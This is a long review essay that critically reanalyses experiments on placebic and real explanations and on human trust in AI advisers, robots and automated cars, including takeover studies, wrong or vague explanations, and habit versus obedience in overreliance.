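Langer and her coauthors concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when they are given a reason, without listening to the reason. When the favour is bigger, they start to listen, and a reason with no content no longer makes them more likely to agree.

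This well-known result rests on small numbers. For the small favour, only five more people agreed when given the empty reason than when given no reason. The published test combined the empty and real reasons and compared them with no reason. An exact test comparing only the empty reason with no reason gives a probability of about 8% that a difference this large would arise by chance. The evidence that the effect depends on the size of the favour is no stronger. The empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points for the small favour and not at all for the large one, but the 95% interval for the difference between those effects runs from about −3 to 70 points.

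Later writers have often overstated the experiment's findings. In *Generalization and truth* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman criticizes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for writing that people rejected bare requests and accepted almost anything that sounded like an explanation. In fact, 60% of people agreed to the bare request when the favour was small, and 76% refused the request with an empty reason when the favour was large. Liberman also points out that the bare request was shorter than the others, and that "because I have to make copies" is such an odd thing to say that some people may have agreed out of pity or bemusement.

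Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the copying machine request with new reasons. In the first study, of 82 people, fewer agreed when the researcher said "because I don't want to wait" than when the researcher claimed to feel really sick. In two further studies, of 42 and 96 people, reasons like "I don't want to wait" got less agreement than the requests Langer and colleagues had used, and neither study reproduced the original pattern. These samples were also too small to rule out some effect of an empty reason. But if people automatically agreed to any request containing "because", a selfish reason should have worked as well as the others, so they apparently heard the reason and disliked it.

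Langer and her coauthors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one usually attributed to them. It is also hard to say that anyone in the experiment made a mistake. Letting a stranger with fewer pages go first takes about a minute, and a person may reasonably decide that this isn't worth an argument, whatever reason the stranger gives. The same reasoning can justify accepting an AI's answer without checking it.

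### Empty reasons in a meal-planning app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the three-group design to software. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to plan a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten people used an app without explanations. Ten saw empty explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw real explanations, which described how the app calculated calories and nutritional values and how certain each recommendation was.

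People rated their trust from 1 to 5, and empty and real explanations had the same median on four of the five trust questions. The exception was the most direct statement, "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", where the median was 3 with no explanation, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. Six of the ten people who saw real explanations strongly agreed with it, compared with three of the ten who saw empty ones. So even here, real explanations may have produced somewhat more trust than empty ones.

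For lunch, the app recommended a salad, which the mother liked least and wanted to avoid if that didn't affect the result too much. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four out of ten people given empty explanations and four out of ten given real ones. Eiband and colleagues describe these results without testing them because the groups were so small. An exact test of zero against four out of ten gives a p-value of about 0.09.

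The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. According to one, "you will reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. The reference to the algorithm adds nothing, but the promise of the best result is a claim about the salad, and it is relevant to whether the mother should put up with it. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her, so they may have been responding to the content of the explanation.

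### A robot that had already gone wrong

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) reports a purer test. Online participants followed a guide robot through a simulated office, and it led them in a figure of eight around a set of cubicles before finding the meeting room. When an emergency began, a crowd ran towards an exit on the left while the robot pointed to one on the right. About 60 people saw each message.

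| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 11.9% |
| "would you like to follow me?" | 22.0% |
| "…because I am a robot?" | 25.0% |
| "…because I am an emergency robot?" | 31.7% |
| "…because I know the closest exit?" | 44.1% |

The results don't establish the claim in the paper's summary that even uninformative explanations make people more likely to follow the robot. The difference between the empty reason ("because I am a robot") and no message was not statistically significant, and the people who saw no message came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

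The robot's explanation should be compared with a request that gives no reason, rather than with silence, because people in the copying-machine experiment who heard no reason still heard a request. Adding "because I am a robot" to "would you like to follow me?" raised the share of people who followed by only three percentage points. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 18.

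What the robot claimed to know seems to have mattered more. Significantly more people followed the robot after the closest-exit message than after the bare request or no message. The message's 19-point lead over the empty reason was not significant in the paper's own test. A simpler comparison, between people who followed the robot and everyone else, gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 36 points for that lead, but this is only suggestive because there are ten pairs of messages to compare. The 44% rate for the closest-exit message looks fairly stable, since 42% of people followed the robot when Nayyar and colleagues used almost the same message in a second experiment.

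That experiment also tested a much longer message, in which the robot described the emergency and how it used its camera to find an unblocked exit. This message persuaded 39% of people, no more than the short version did, and people took about seven seconds longer to get out. The short version had already told people what they wanted to know, and the further reasons seem only to have delayed them.

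Both exits were equally far away, so we can't say whether people were right to follow the robot. The most effective message suggested that the robot's exit was closer, which it wasn't. Participants couldn't check this before choosing, and their only evidence of the robot's sense of direction was the figure of eight. So the content affected their choices, but hardly because it helped them judge the robot.

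### Explanations that teach, and explanations that backfire

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) reports a larger three-group experiment with 189 people. Participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start drawing their state pension. The best age depends on how long they live and whether they are married. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. One group also saw an empty explanation ("Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual"). Another saw a real one, for example that a person with a long life ahead should wait to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

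People who had seen real explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after none. The difference between real and empty explanations was statistically significant. Empty explanations were no better than none, a finding the researchers supported with an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. An ordinary test would have been weaker support, because it can fail to find a difference when the sample is small.

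People were about equally satisfied with the program whether its explanations were real or empty. But contrary to the researchers' prediction, they were no more satisfied with their practice after empty explanations than after none. The experiment measured what people learned, and nobody had to decide whether to accept advice.

Other results on empty explanations are mixed. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Pias and colleagues in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and one by Liu in which they increased trust only when people thought a human, rather than a machine, had written them. If Liu is right, a result about strangers at a copying machine may not apply to cars and chatbots.

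An explanation can also make people less willing to follow a system. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them predictions from a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw a fluent justification that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with these bogus explanations, yet they reported trusting it more. Only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, however. The group that saw the explanations had also spent longer on the songs and guessed better (70% right against 63%) before seeing any advice, so they may have had better reason to keep their own answers.

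In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations of a software agent's behaviour lowered trust compared with no explanation. People trusted the agent more when it explained only why it had done one thing instead of another. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or complicated. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any explanation increases trust, whatever its content.

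Researchers sometimes compare explanations to placebos without testing the comparison. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that people welcomed an AI's explanations and looked at them, but did not accept significantly more of its advice. The paper likens this to a placebic explanation, which people find reassuring without evaluating it. That is possible, but the empty reason at the copying machine became famous because it changed what people did, and these explanations didn't. People may also have read the explanations carefully and found that they matched what they already thought. Testing an empty version as well would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

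### Whether people weigh reasons apart from conclusions

If the content of a reason matters, people should care which reason they get even when the conclusion stays the same. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, come close to testing this. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, the advisers would have replied roughly as follows:

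- Go, because being there shows that you care (this matches both her decision and her reasons).
- Go, because turning up is good for your reputation (this matches only her decision).
- Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself (this matches only her reasons).

A participant's decision here means the one her questionnaire answers favour. Participants picked the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the adviser that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31%, and the one that matched only their decision 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own view if it rests on values they share.

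The figures would fit equally well if people had ignored the reasons. The adviser chosen 40% of the time was the only one to recommend the option that people's questionnaire answers counted against. Suppose people ignored the reasons and preferred that option in 40% of cases. They would then have picked that adviser 40% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two, at 30% each, which is almost exactly what happened. Comparing the two advisers that recommended the same decision tests the effect of the reasons directly, and the gap there was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −3.7 to 7.2.

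A fourth adviser that recommended the other option for reasons the person didn't share would have helped settle the question. The researchers had written such replies but showed each participant only three of the four. The study is therefore poor evidence that people weigh reasons separately, but it doesn't show that they ignore them either.

Participants also chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say, and their preference for the adviser that matched only their reasons faded. They turned down all three advisers in 12% of cases when they only had to consult one, and in 38% when the adviser would act for them. All of these choices were hypothetical.

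### Why an effect of content isn't enough

On this evidence, the presence of a reason may have some effect, perhaps mostly when little is at stake, and its content probably has a larger one. These effects wouldn't show that people use explanations to judge when a system is right. Suppose a system is right half the time, and researchers measure how often people accept its outputs after no explanation, an empty one and a real one. The table includes a persuasive and an informative version of the real explanation, as in the earlier example of 100 questions.

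| Explanation | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Empty | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Real, persuasive | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Real, informative | 95% | 65% | 80% |

In either case, a researcher who recorded only the last column would find a 5-point effect of presence and a 15-point effect of content. The explanation "Because I know the closest exit" may well belong in the third row.

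The experiments with copiers, salads and exits can't fill in the middle columns, because none of them included advice that was clearly right in some cases and clearly wrong in others. Spillner and colleagues did use right and wrong predictions, but they had no group with real explanations. For the braking car, a researcher would need some stops for real obstacles and some for plastic bags. Both kinds of stop would have to be tested with no message, with "I am braking because I need to slow down" and with a message describing what the car has detected. If the last message makes drivers more willing to overrule the car when it brakes for bags but not when it brakes for real obstacles, its content is helping them judge.

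## What explanations from cars change in drivers

In most experiments on in-car explanations, the car drives correctly throughout. Researchers can learn whether an explanation makes people feel better about the car and whether it makes them drive better when they control it, but not whether it helps them tell good braking from bad, because the car never brakes badly.

### Messages about automatic braking

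In one of the earliest of these experiments, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. They steered and controlled their speed, but the car braked by itself when something like debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard no message.

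Afterwards, the students rated how well adjectives described the car. Those who had heard a reason, whether or not they also heard "car is braking", rated it higher than those who hadn't (24.32 against 21.35). The paper's title and one of its captions call this index trust, but it combines ratings for "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable". Only "reliable" comes close to trust as Lee and See define it, and a driver could call a car dominant because she dislikes it. "Acceptance", the paper's other name for the index, is more accurate.

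Koo and colleagues also recorded collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and road-edge excursions, in which the car crosses the edge of the road. Only road-edge excursions differed significantly between the groups. Students who heard only "car is braking" had the most, averaging 2.81, and students who also heard the reason had the fewest, averaging 1.06. Among students who weren't told what the car was doing, hearing the reason made no difference to these excursions.

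By a rough calculation from the published figures, adding the reason to the message "car is braking" prevented between 0.8 and 2.7 excursions per drive. The effect is less certain than that range suggests, because the researchers tested six measures and found a difference on one. If the messages had no effect on driving and the six measures were independent, at least one measure would still have a 6% chance of showing an interaction this strong.

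Koo and colleagues report that students who heard the safest message, which had both parts, felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated, while those who heard only the reason felt the least. According to the paper, a higher score on the emotion index means a more positive feeling, yet the group described as least positive has the higher score (15.57, against 11.75 for the most positive). Both scores are also too high to be averages of ratings from 1 to 10. The most likely explanation is that they are sums of the three negative ratings, in which case the written conclusion is correct and the description of the scale is wrong. The published significance level is also wrong, because F(1, 60) = 5.90 gives a p-value of about 0.02, not below 0.001.

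Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only "car is braking" made students steer worse because it implies that the car is in charge, which makes drivers passive. This is an interpretation, since the researchers didn't measure how responsible the students felt. It also has to explain why students who heard the same words followed by a reason steered best. The researchers also suggest that drivers who hear only what the car is doing don't understand the situation. Perhaps these drivers search for the cause when they should be watching the lane, while drivers who also hear "due to obstacle ahead" know where to look.

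The explanation may have improved driving by describing the road, in which case the students didn't need to learn the car's strengths and weaknesses to benefit, and a simple hazard warning might have worked as well. The paper reports no false braking, so someone who believed every message would have done as well as someone who judged each one. The students were also steering for themselves when they strayed off the road, so their straying doesn't measure how much they relied on the automatic brakes.

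### Explaining before or after the car acts

A message one second before the car brakes leaves little time to think. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels about 13 metres in that second. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, gave people more time. Their 32 participants rode in a simulated Level 4 car, which drove itself for the whole trip. Each person took four rides of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events.

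On one ride, a voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand, with messages such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On another, the explanation came within a second after the action. On a third, the voice explained what the car was about to do and asked for permission. The fourth ride had no explanations.

Du and colleagues found that people trusted the car most when it explained an action before taking it. Explanations given afterwards had no detectable effect on trust, and when the researchers averaged the rides with early and late explanations, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation. They conclude that explanations raise trust only if the car gives them before it acts.

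They reason that an early explanation reduces uncertainty and prevents alarm, but anxiety and mental workload didn't differ significantly between the rides, which fits poorly with that reasoning. The paper also lists different events for each kind of ride. The car slowed for an oversized vehicle on the ride with early explanations and changed lanes around a stopped truck on the ride with late ones, so some of the difference in trust may come from the events.

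The result for asking permission depends on how the researchers measured trust. On a questionnaire, the car that asked permission scored lower on trust than the car that explained and then acted. When participants ranked the four rides by trust, these two ranked about equally, and both ranked above the rides with late explanations or none. Participants also thought the car that asked permission was less intelligent. Asking permission was the only feature that let people reject an action before it happened, but a designer who wanted high questionnaire scores would remove it.

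Researchers at the Technical University of Munich studied explanations that follow a takeover request. Forty people rode in a simulated Level 3 car and received three requests, some with a more obvious cause than others. Half of them then learned the reason for each request. This group felt more strongly that they understood the system and why it had handed over control, but the researchers found no overall effect on trust or acceptance.

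Trust fell among drivers who got explanations after a takeover caused by roadworks, but stayed level among drivers who got no explanations. A driver who learns that her car can't handle roadworks has good reason to trust it less, since she will meet roadworks again. The fall may therefore be calibration. It may also be chance, because the researchers compared several situations and only one showed a fall. A better test would be whether drivers who had heard the explanation watched the road more closely at the next roadworks than those who hadn't.

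Du and colleagues cite the Munich result as support for their conclusion about timing, since earlier studies that gave explanations beforehand had found higher trust or acceptance. The result fits that conclusion, but the studies also differ in what the cars did and in what the messages conveyed, such as a warning before a lane change or a reason for giving up control.

### Whether to explain at all

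Passengers can sometimes already see what an explanation would tell them. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 41 people rode as passengers in a virtual Level 4 car, sometimes watching the road and sometimes using a phone. On some rides, a voice announced every event immediately. On others, it announced an event immediately, after 20 seconds or not at all, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

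Passengers found the selective voice much less intrusive (2.14 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale). They also found it less useful (3.71 against 4.51), because it left things out. Average trust in the decision to speak or stay silent was almost identical, at 4.96 and 4.95.

The comments show that some participants used the messages to learn what the car had detected. One said that hearing about an event "confirms that the car noticed the event too", and another that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." For such a passenger, an announcement about a pedestrian she can already see adds nothing new about the road, but it isn't a placebic explanation, because it gives her evidence of what the car can detect, which she can check by looking through the windscreen.

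People who already trusted automated vehicles were happier with the selective voice, and their prior trust correlated at 0.72 with how much more they trusted its decisions. If a car let passengers choose how much it explained, the people most inclined to trust it would presumably hear the least. Hamid and colleagues couldn't test whether that matters, since their car handled every event correctly.

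### Takeovers and interventions

Ratings of trust needn't match behaviour, so some researchers have looked at what drivers do when the car hands over control. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put a small humanoid robot in a simulated Level 3 car. The robot told drivers about events on the road and asked them to take over when the car couldn't handle conditions such as fog or construction work. Everything it told 15 of the drivers was true, while a third of what it told the other 15 was false.

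Each driver took two drives. On the first, the robot gave the whole explanation at once. On the second, it gave only a short message, and drivers could say "more information" to hear the rest. Drivers could refuse a takeover request, and the car then avoided the obstacle by itself.

Drivers with the inaccurate robot complied significantly less often than drivers with the accurate one when the robot gave short messages, but not when it gave full explanations. Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations stopped drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's accuracy. If so, the explanations produced compliance rather than appropriate trust.

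But drivers refused only nine of 240 requests. The paper's test statistics and the total of nine match the counts below.

| What the robot gave drivers | Refused a request: accurate robot | Refused a request: inaccurate robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Short message, more on request | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

If these counts are right, the supposed effect of full explanations depends on three people. When the messages were short, one more driver refused the inaccurate robot and two fewer refused the accurate one. Even the significant result is fragile, since an exact test of none out of 15 against four out of 15 gives a p-value of about 0.10, compared with the published 0.035. The short messages always came on the second drive, after drivers with the inaccurate robot had heard more of its mistakes, so those drivers might have begun to refuse requests then whatever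 kind of message they heard.

It is also unclear whether the drivers who took over or those who refused made the better decision. A request to take over can be right even if the information about the road is false, and a driver who hears "please take over" has good reason to act promptly even if she doubts the details. But refusing had no penalty, because the car handled the situation without the driver. A refusal may therefore show distrust without being evidence of good judgement.

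Takeover times give clearer evidence that the robot's inaccuracy affected the drivers. Drivers with the accurate robot took control 1.54 seconds after the request, and those with the inaccurate one took control after 2.45 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra time. Taylor and colleagues think the slower drivers were looking for confirmation before they acted, which would be sensible when a source is unreliable but dangerous in an emergency. The two groups' scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly, so the questionnaire did not detect a change that was visible in their behaviour. The kind of explanation made no detectable difference to takeover time.

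Nine of the 30 drivers never asked for more information, and only three asked about more than four of the events. Some pointed out that asking could be dangerous under time pressure. Fok and Weld's account would predict that drivers seldom ask, since an explanation that takes the driver's attention during a takeover may not be worth having.

*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (August 2026) is a dataset from a larger simulator study of Level 3 takeovers, in which 64 people used either a basic display or an explanatory one. The explanatory display did not significantly shorten takeover time, whether the takeover was planned or unplanned, but it made takeovers smoother. The car's sideways speed varied 46% less and its steering angle 58% less.

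Smoother steering is usually safer, although a driver sometimes has to turn sharply to avoid an obstacle. As in the automatic braking experiment, the display may have helped simply by telling drivers what was happening.

Trust also rose by more than 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put the average driver with the explanatory display above about 92% of those with the basic one. The dataset's description suggests that the display may have worked by "calibrating appropriate trust", but the experiment varied only the display and the stage of the task. It did not compare a better car with a worse one, so the large rise in trust could equally be overtrust.

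Future cars may also overrule the driver by blocking her input or taking control, for example when there is immediate danger. In *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) showed 46 people different text messages after such interventions in a simulator. Messages that gave the reason for the intervention increased understanding, trust and appropriate reliance compared with messages about who had control. This is the most favourable result for explanations among the studies of drivers, and it agrees with the higher acceptance of the braking car when its message was "obstacle ahead". But people's opinion of the intervention depended mainly on the driving situation and only slightly on the messages, perhaps because a driver who can see why the car stopped her doesn't need to read about it.

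### Wrong explanations for good driving

If people accept any explanation without testing it, a wrong one should affect them the same way as a right one. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 232 people, who watched short videos of a simulated car handling situations such as a pedestrian in the road or a driver running a red light. Each person saw nine scenes three times each, and only the explanation changed between viewings of the same scene.

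For example, if the car was braking for a pedestrian, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and the worst version also got the action wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

| Rating | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
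| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People noticed the errors and disliked them. The researchers were surprised that confidence in the car's driving (bottom row) fell by almost half between the best and worst explanations, although the car drove the same way. Among explanations that got the action wrong, confidence was about 0.45 points lower when the action described would have caused a crash.

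One could call this miscalibration, because many participants would still have taken the wheel even though they could see that the car was driving well. Lee and See want trust to attach to particular functions, so trust in the steering should depend on how well the car steers.

But a description of the road can also be evidence about the driving. Suppose a passenger thinks her car is equally likely to be competent or careless. A competent car handles a scene like this one safely 99% of the time and a careless one 95% of the time, so one good performance tells her very little. Now suppose the driving and the explanations both depend on the same object detector. The competent car misdescribes 2% of scenes and the careless one 20%. If she sees a well-handled scene with a wrong description, the odds that her car is careless are:

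(0.95 × 0.20) : (0.99 × 0.02), or nearly 10 to 1

She would be right to worry. But if a separate program wrote the explanations and got 10% of them wrong in either kind of car, the wrong description would not be evidence about the driving, and the odds would stay about even.

So whether the inference is sensible depends on how engineers built the car, which a passenger can't see. Kaufman and colleagues recognise this and suggest separate indicators to reassure passengers that a car with faulty explanations can still drive well. They warn that such indicators could mislead if the explanation and driving systems are connected. Two thirds of the explanations participants heard were wrong, and an object detector with that error rate would be very unreliable. Given what participants could know, some loss of confidence seems reasonable, though it is hard to say whether they lost the right amount.

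The experiment is evidence against the idea that people accept any explanation regardless of its content. Participants compared the explanation with the road, which is easy when a pedestrian is in plain view. But the driving was always good, so they were only telling good explanations from bad ones. When a wrong explanation made participants prefer to take control, they were rejecting a car that had handled the scene correctly. The experiment also had no videos without explanations, so we can't tell whether correct explanations raised confidence or only wrong ones lowered it.

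### Vague explanations

A designer could avoid such embarrassments by making explanations less specific. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tried this with 39 people, who took three rides in a virtual Level 4 car. On one ride, the explanations were general enough to hide any mistake in what the car had detected, calling a cyclist a "vehicle" and a red light a "traffic sign". On the other two rides, the explanations were specific, and one in 22 were wrong on one ride and 12 in 24 on the other. One wrong explanation said the car was moving because the traffic light was switched off, when it was green. None of the mistakes affected the driving. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

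| Explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Omeiza and colleagues had expected vague explanations to make people feel safer, but people felt no safer with them than with specific explanations that contained one mistake. When half the specific explanations were wrong, people were significantly more anxious than on either of the other rides and felt less safe than when only one was wrong.

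Vague explanations have a drawback that these ratings don't show. Passengers can check a specific explanation against what they see. If the car's detection got much worse, passengers given specific explanations would hear more mistakes and could start to worry, while those given vague ones would hear the same words as before and stay calm. The calm passengers' trust would then fail the test in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which is whether trust changes when the system does.

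This matters less if the mistakes are harmless. Omeiza and colleagues doubt that passengers need to know when a car takes a van for a bus, and they recommend giving different people different amounts of detail. Engineers and remote operators can use a list of small errors, but it may only make a passenger who can't take over anxious.

### Displays that reveal a failure

An explanation can also be visual, such as a display of what the car has detected or where it plans to go. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested such displays on real roads using mixed reality. Passengers who could see what the car had detected trusted it more, felt safer and reported understanding the situation better, even though the display gave no reasons for the car's actions. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*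 (2026) reviews other studies with real vehicles that found similar benefits. These studies measured how passengers experienced the ride, so they don't show how the displays affect someone who has to catch the car's mistakes.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had 48 experienced drivers supervise a simulated Level 2 car that failed six times without warning. Each time, it overlooked a hazard such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and the driver had to notice and take over. The drivers had practised one such failure beforehand.

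The drivers were split into four equal groups. The first had no special display. The second saw coloured boxes, projected onto their view of the road, around everything the car had detected. The third saw a green line along the car's planned path, and the fourth saw both. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it or the green line ran straight into it. The displays therefore contained the kind of clue that supporters of explanations hope for, one that appears when the car is about to make a mistake.

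Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures, and the display made no significant difference. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the displays help indirectly. The boxes made drivers feel more aware of the situation, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and drivers who felt more aware took over more often. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so avoiding a pedestrian may have made them feel more aware.

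Drivers' trust in the car was 16 points higher with the green line than with no display, and 21 points higher with the line and boxes together, on a scale where the average rating was 46. The combined display produced the most trust, even though the car had just failed to detect a hazard, but drivers who saw it were significantly less aware than those who saw only the boxes.

This looks more like a warning sign than a strength of showing the car's intentions, which is how Wang and colleagues present it. But the drivers may have trusted the car more because they could see what it was about to do and expected to catch its mistakes. In that case, they were trusting the car and display together, and might have been right to. To distinguish this from overtrust, researchers would need to know whether drivers who could see the green line looked away from the road more often between failures.

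### Which view the driving evidence favours

The table sorts the main experiments by what they measured and whether the car made mistakes. None of them compares how often people override the car's good and bad actions.

| Experiment | People | What it measured | The car's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | 64 | Feelings, driving | None reported |
| Du and colleagues | 32 | Feelings | None |
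| Hamid and colleagues | 41 | Feelings, pupil size | None |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 232 | Feelings, stated choices | In explanations only |
| Omeiza and colleagues | 39 | Feelings, eye movements | In explanations only |
| Taylor and colleagues | 30 | Feelings, takeovers, driving | In information about the road |
| Wang and colleagues | 48 | Feelings, takeovers, brain and muscle activity | In every test event |

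These studies give little support to the view that explanations calibrate trust. The best sign of calibration is the fall in trust after roadworks in the Munich study, but that is one result among several. When the car was failing, drivers trusted it more if it displayed its plans.

That last result and the large rise in trust in the 2026 takeover study both fit the view that explanations win agreement whether or not the system is right. But the experiments with wrong explanations contradict a simple version of that view, because people noticed when the explanation didn't match the road and thought less of the car as a result.

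The evidence best fits the view that explanations help when they make checking easier. People in cars can check a claim about a pedestrian at a glance, and they responded to errors they could see. Some wanted messages about things in plain view, because the messages showed that the car had detected them. Drivers with an inaccurate robot took longer to act, perhaps because they were checking. The evidence doesn't show whether drivers who notice a discrepancy go on to override the car's bad actions and leave its good ones alone.

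Counting only the failures that drivers catch wouldn't show whether a display has made their trust more appropriate. Suppose a car fails in 10 out of 1,000 situations. Without a display, a driver takes over in eight of the 10 failures and needlessly in 50 of the other 990 situations. With one, she takes over in nine of the failures and needlessly in 149 of the other situations. She catches one more failure, but mainly because she takes over more readily. Her ability to tell failures from other situations has fallen slightly, from a d′ of about 2.5 to 2.3.

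Wang and colleagues recorded when drivers took over outside the test events, but they analyzed only the failures. Researchers could calculate discrimination for each display if they counted takeovers in comparable situations that the car was handling correctly. They would also need to include failures in which the display looks normal, since a car that misses a pedestrian may still show the rest of the road convincingly. Most of these sessions lasted about an hour or less, which is too short to show whether drivers still compare the explanation with the road after months of use.

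## How habit and obedience show up in experiments

A driver may let her car brake for plastic bags out of habit, because it has braked correctly hundreds of times and she no longer looks up. This habit persists after following the system is no longer justified. Another driver may see the bag but defer to the car out of obedience, because she thinks it has the authority to decide. A reminder to watch the road might help the first driver, but it would do little for the second, who has already seen the bag.

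### What each cause predicts

Habit needs repetition, so it should be weak at first and grow with use. Obedience can be strong from the first use, and it should depend on how much authority the system seems to have. The table shows how researchers could tell the two apart.

| Test | Result if people follow from habit | Result if people obey |
|---|---|---|
| Place the same error early or late in a run of correct outputs | They accept it more often late in the run | Its position matters little |
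| Make the system less reliable halfway through | They keep accepting for a while, then adjust | They keep accepting while its authority lasts |
| Give the system a more official label but no new information | Little changes | They accept more |
| Record where people look and how fast they respond | They look less and respond faster | They may look, hesitate and still accept |

When people miss an error after a long run of correct outputs, it can show that they have stopped checking, but they may have had a good reason to stop. By a standard rule for such estimates, someone who starts with no idea how reliable a system is should expect a 17% chance that the next output is wrong after four correct outputs in a row, and about 2% after 40, so checking is much less useful by then.

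A drop in reliability is a better test, provided people find out about the errors. If a system falls from 95% correct to 50%, errors become ten times as common. Someone who initially gave such a drop a 1% chance should put it at about 50% after two errors in a row and about 90% after three. If she still accepts everything after five errors in a row, she isn't tracking the system's performance. Asking her how reliable she thinks the system is helps to rule out blanket trust, because someone acting from habit may know that it has got worse and still accept what it does.

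A label can test for obedience only if it gives no evidence of how well the system works. "Certified by the transport ministry" is some evidence that a car works well, so a driver may sensibly follow the car's advice more often. Researchers can reduce this problem by showing everyone the same record of the car's successes and failures.

Fast acceptance alone is weak evidence of why a person accepted. A driver who immediately lets the car brake may be acting from habit, or she may have seen the obstacle before the car did. People also get quicker at most tasks with practice. Even in research on cars, the link between trust and response time is disputed. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) describes one study in which drivers who could see the car's level of uncertainty trusted it less and took over faster, and another that found no reliable effect of initial trust on takeover time.

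Comparing responses to right and wrong outputs is more informative. If a driver looks at the road longer when the car brakes for a bag than when it brakes for a lorry, she has probably noticed a difference, even if she lets the car brake both times.

### Long series of tasks

Participants in experiments on AI advice often answer dozens of similar questions. Bansal and colleagues' participants judged 50 reviews, for example, and Buçinca and colleagues' judged 26 meals. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked whether these long series cause some of the overreliance that researchers report.

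In one experiment, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography and was wrong once in every block of five. Some participants also saw highlighted words that explained the prediction. Some participants did all 50 biographies in one session, while others did ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

In the single session, people accepted about 47% of the AI's wrong predictions in the first block and 60% in the last, according to the fitted trend. They also spent less time on each biography and agreed with more of the AI's predictions overall, so they must have accepted more of the right ones too. This looks like a growing bias toward accepting whatever the AI predicted.

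People in the short sessions accepted more wrong predictions on average, even though they spent longer on each biography, which counts against tiredness as the cause. Their overreliance rose over time if they saw highlights and fell slightly if they didn't. These differences are uncertain because each group had only about 12 people, and the analysis treated a group's ten blocks as separate evidence although the same people produced them. When the researchers compared individual participants, neither session length nor highlights made a significant difference.

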